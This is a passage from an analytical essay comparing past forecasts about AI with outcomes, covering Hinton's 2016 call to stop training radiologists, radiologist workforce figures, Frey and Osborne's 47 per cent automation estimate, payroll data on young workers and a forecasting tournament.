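Customer uptake was a further limit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

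### Hinton and the radiologists

Forecasts about jobs have had more time to prove right or wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage disagreed. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* reports that many other experts were making similar predictions.

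Ten years later, the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Medicare records show a larger rise of 17.3 per cent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (ITN, 2024). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals could not fill all their vacancies.

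Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The prediction is hard to score because Hinton did not say which scans he meant or how to measure whether AI was better than radiologists. American regulators have approved more than 700 AI models for radiology. A few approved systems can work without a doctor looking at the image, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

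The advice would have done harm. American programmes took on at least 1,090 trainee radiologists a year, by the figures in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and training takes five or six years. If they had stopped in 2016, about five years' worth of new radiologists would have been missing by 2026:

5 × 1,090 ≈ 5,500

or roughly 15 per cent of the profession, during a shortage.

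Hinton's forecast of fewer radiologists depended on image analysis, which he was an expert on, but also on radiologists' other duties, insurance rules and demand for scans, which he was not. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and that public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that demand grew, with radiologists' case loads rising by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster.

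*AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a different result from the same technology in China. iKang, a company that runs more than 150 health-screening centres and reads seven or eight million images a year, gave the first reading to AI and reduced its number of radiologists, mainly junior ones. Screening is the part of radiology closest to what Hinton had in mind, because it produces huge numbers of similar images.

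### Jobs at risk and young workers

Two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers, a figure that has been widely quoted. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on descriptions of the work.

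Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do, perhaps within "a decade or two", with the longer period ending in 2033. They did not predict how many of those jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. ITIF (2022), a think tank that generally favours new technology, describes it that way and points out that nothing of the kind had happened after nine years. American employment grew in the decade after the estimate.

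Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check than their total. Between 2013 and 2018, it predicted which occupations would shrink no better than a simple measure of how routine the work was. They also misjudged what AI would learn first. They gave application developers only a 4 per cent chance of automation, but writing software is now one of the things AI does best. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) re-examine the obstacles that were supposed to protect such jobs and describe how language models and better robots have reduced them.

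The strongest sign so far that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025, using records from a large American payroll company, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady. AI may not explain all of the fall, because interest rates rose sharply over the same period and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The evidence from iKang's junior radiologists and Anthropic's smaller share of junior technical recruits is consistent with this finding, but it covers only two companies.

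Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. The payroll figures have moved in the direction he predicted, but by much less, and his deadline is still several years away.

### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

In most of these cases, forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do and overestimated the effects they would have. Weak links would explain both errors. A test measures one ability, which can improve very quickly, but the time a company saves or the number of people it employs depends on whatever improves most slowly.

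Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend on companies building expensive plants. The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so these results are better evidence than well-known examples such as Hinton's remark, which is famous because radiologists thrived.

There is still little evidence. The test results largely reflect one advance in language models, and the best evidence on effects comes from 16 programmers using tools that are long out of date. People have also overestimated what machines can do, as Herbert Simon did in the 1960s. Forecasts of effects could still prove too low, particularly the economists' expectation that growth will hardly change by 2030.

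The tournament's next questions resolve in that year. They include what share of adults in rich countries will be working or looking for work, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 domain experts gave a 9 per cent chance that Bostrom would say this, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent.
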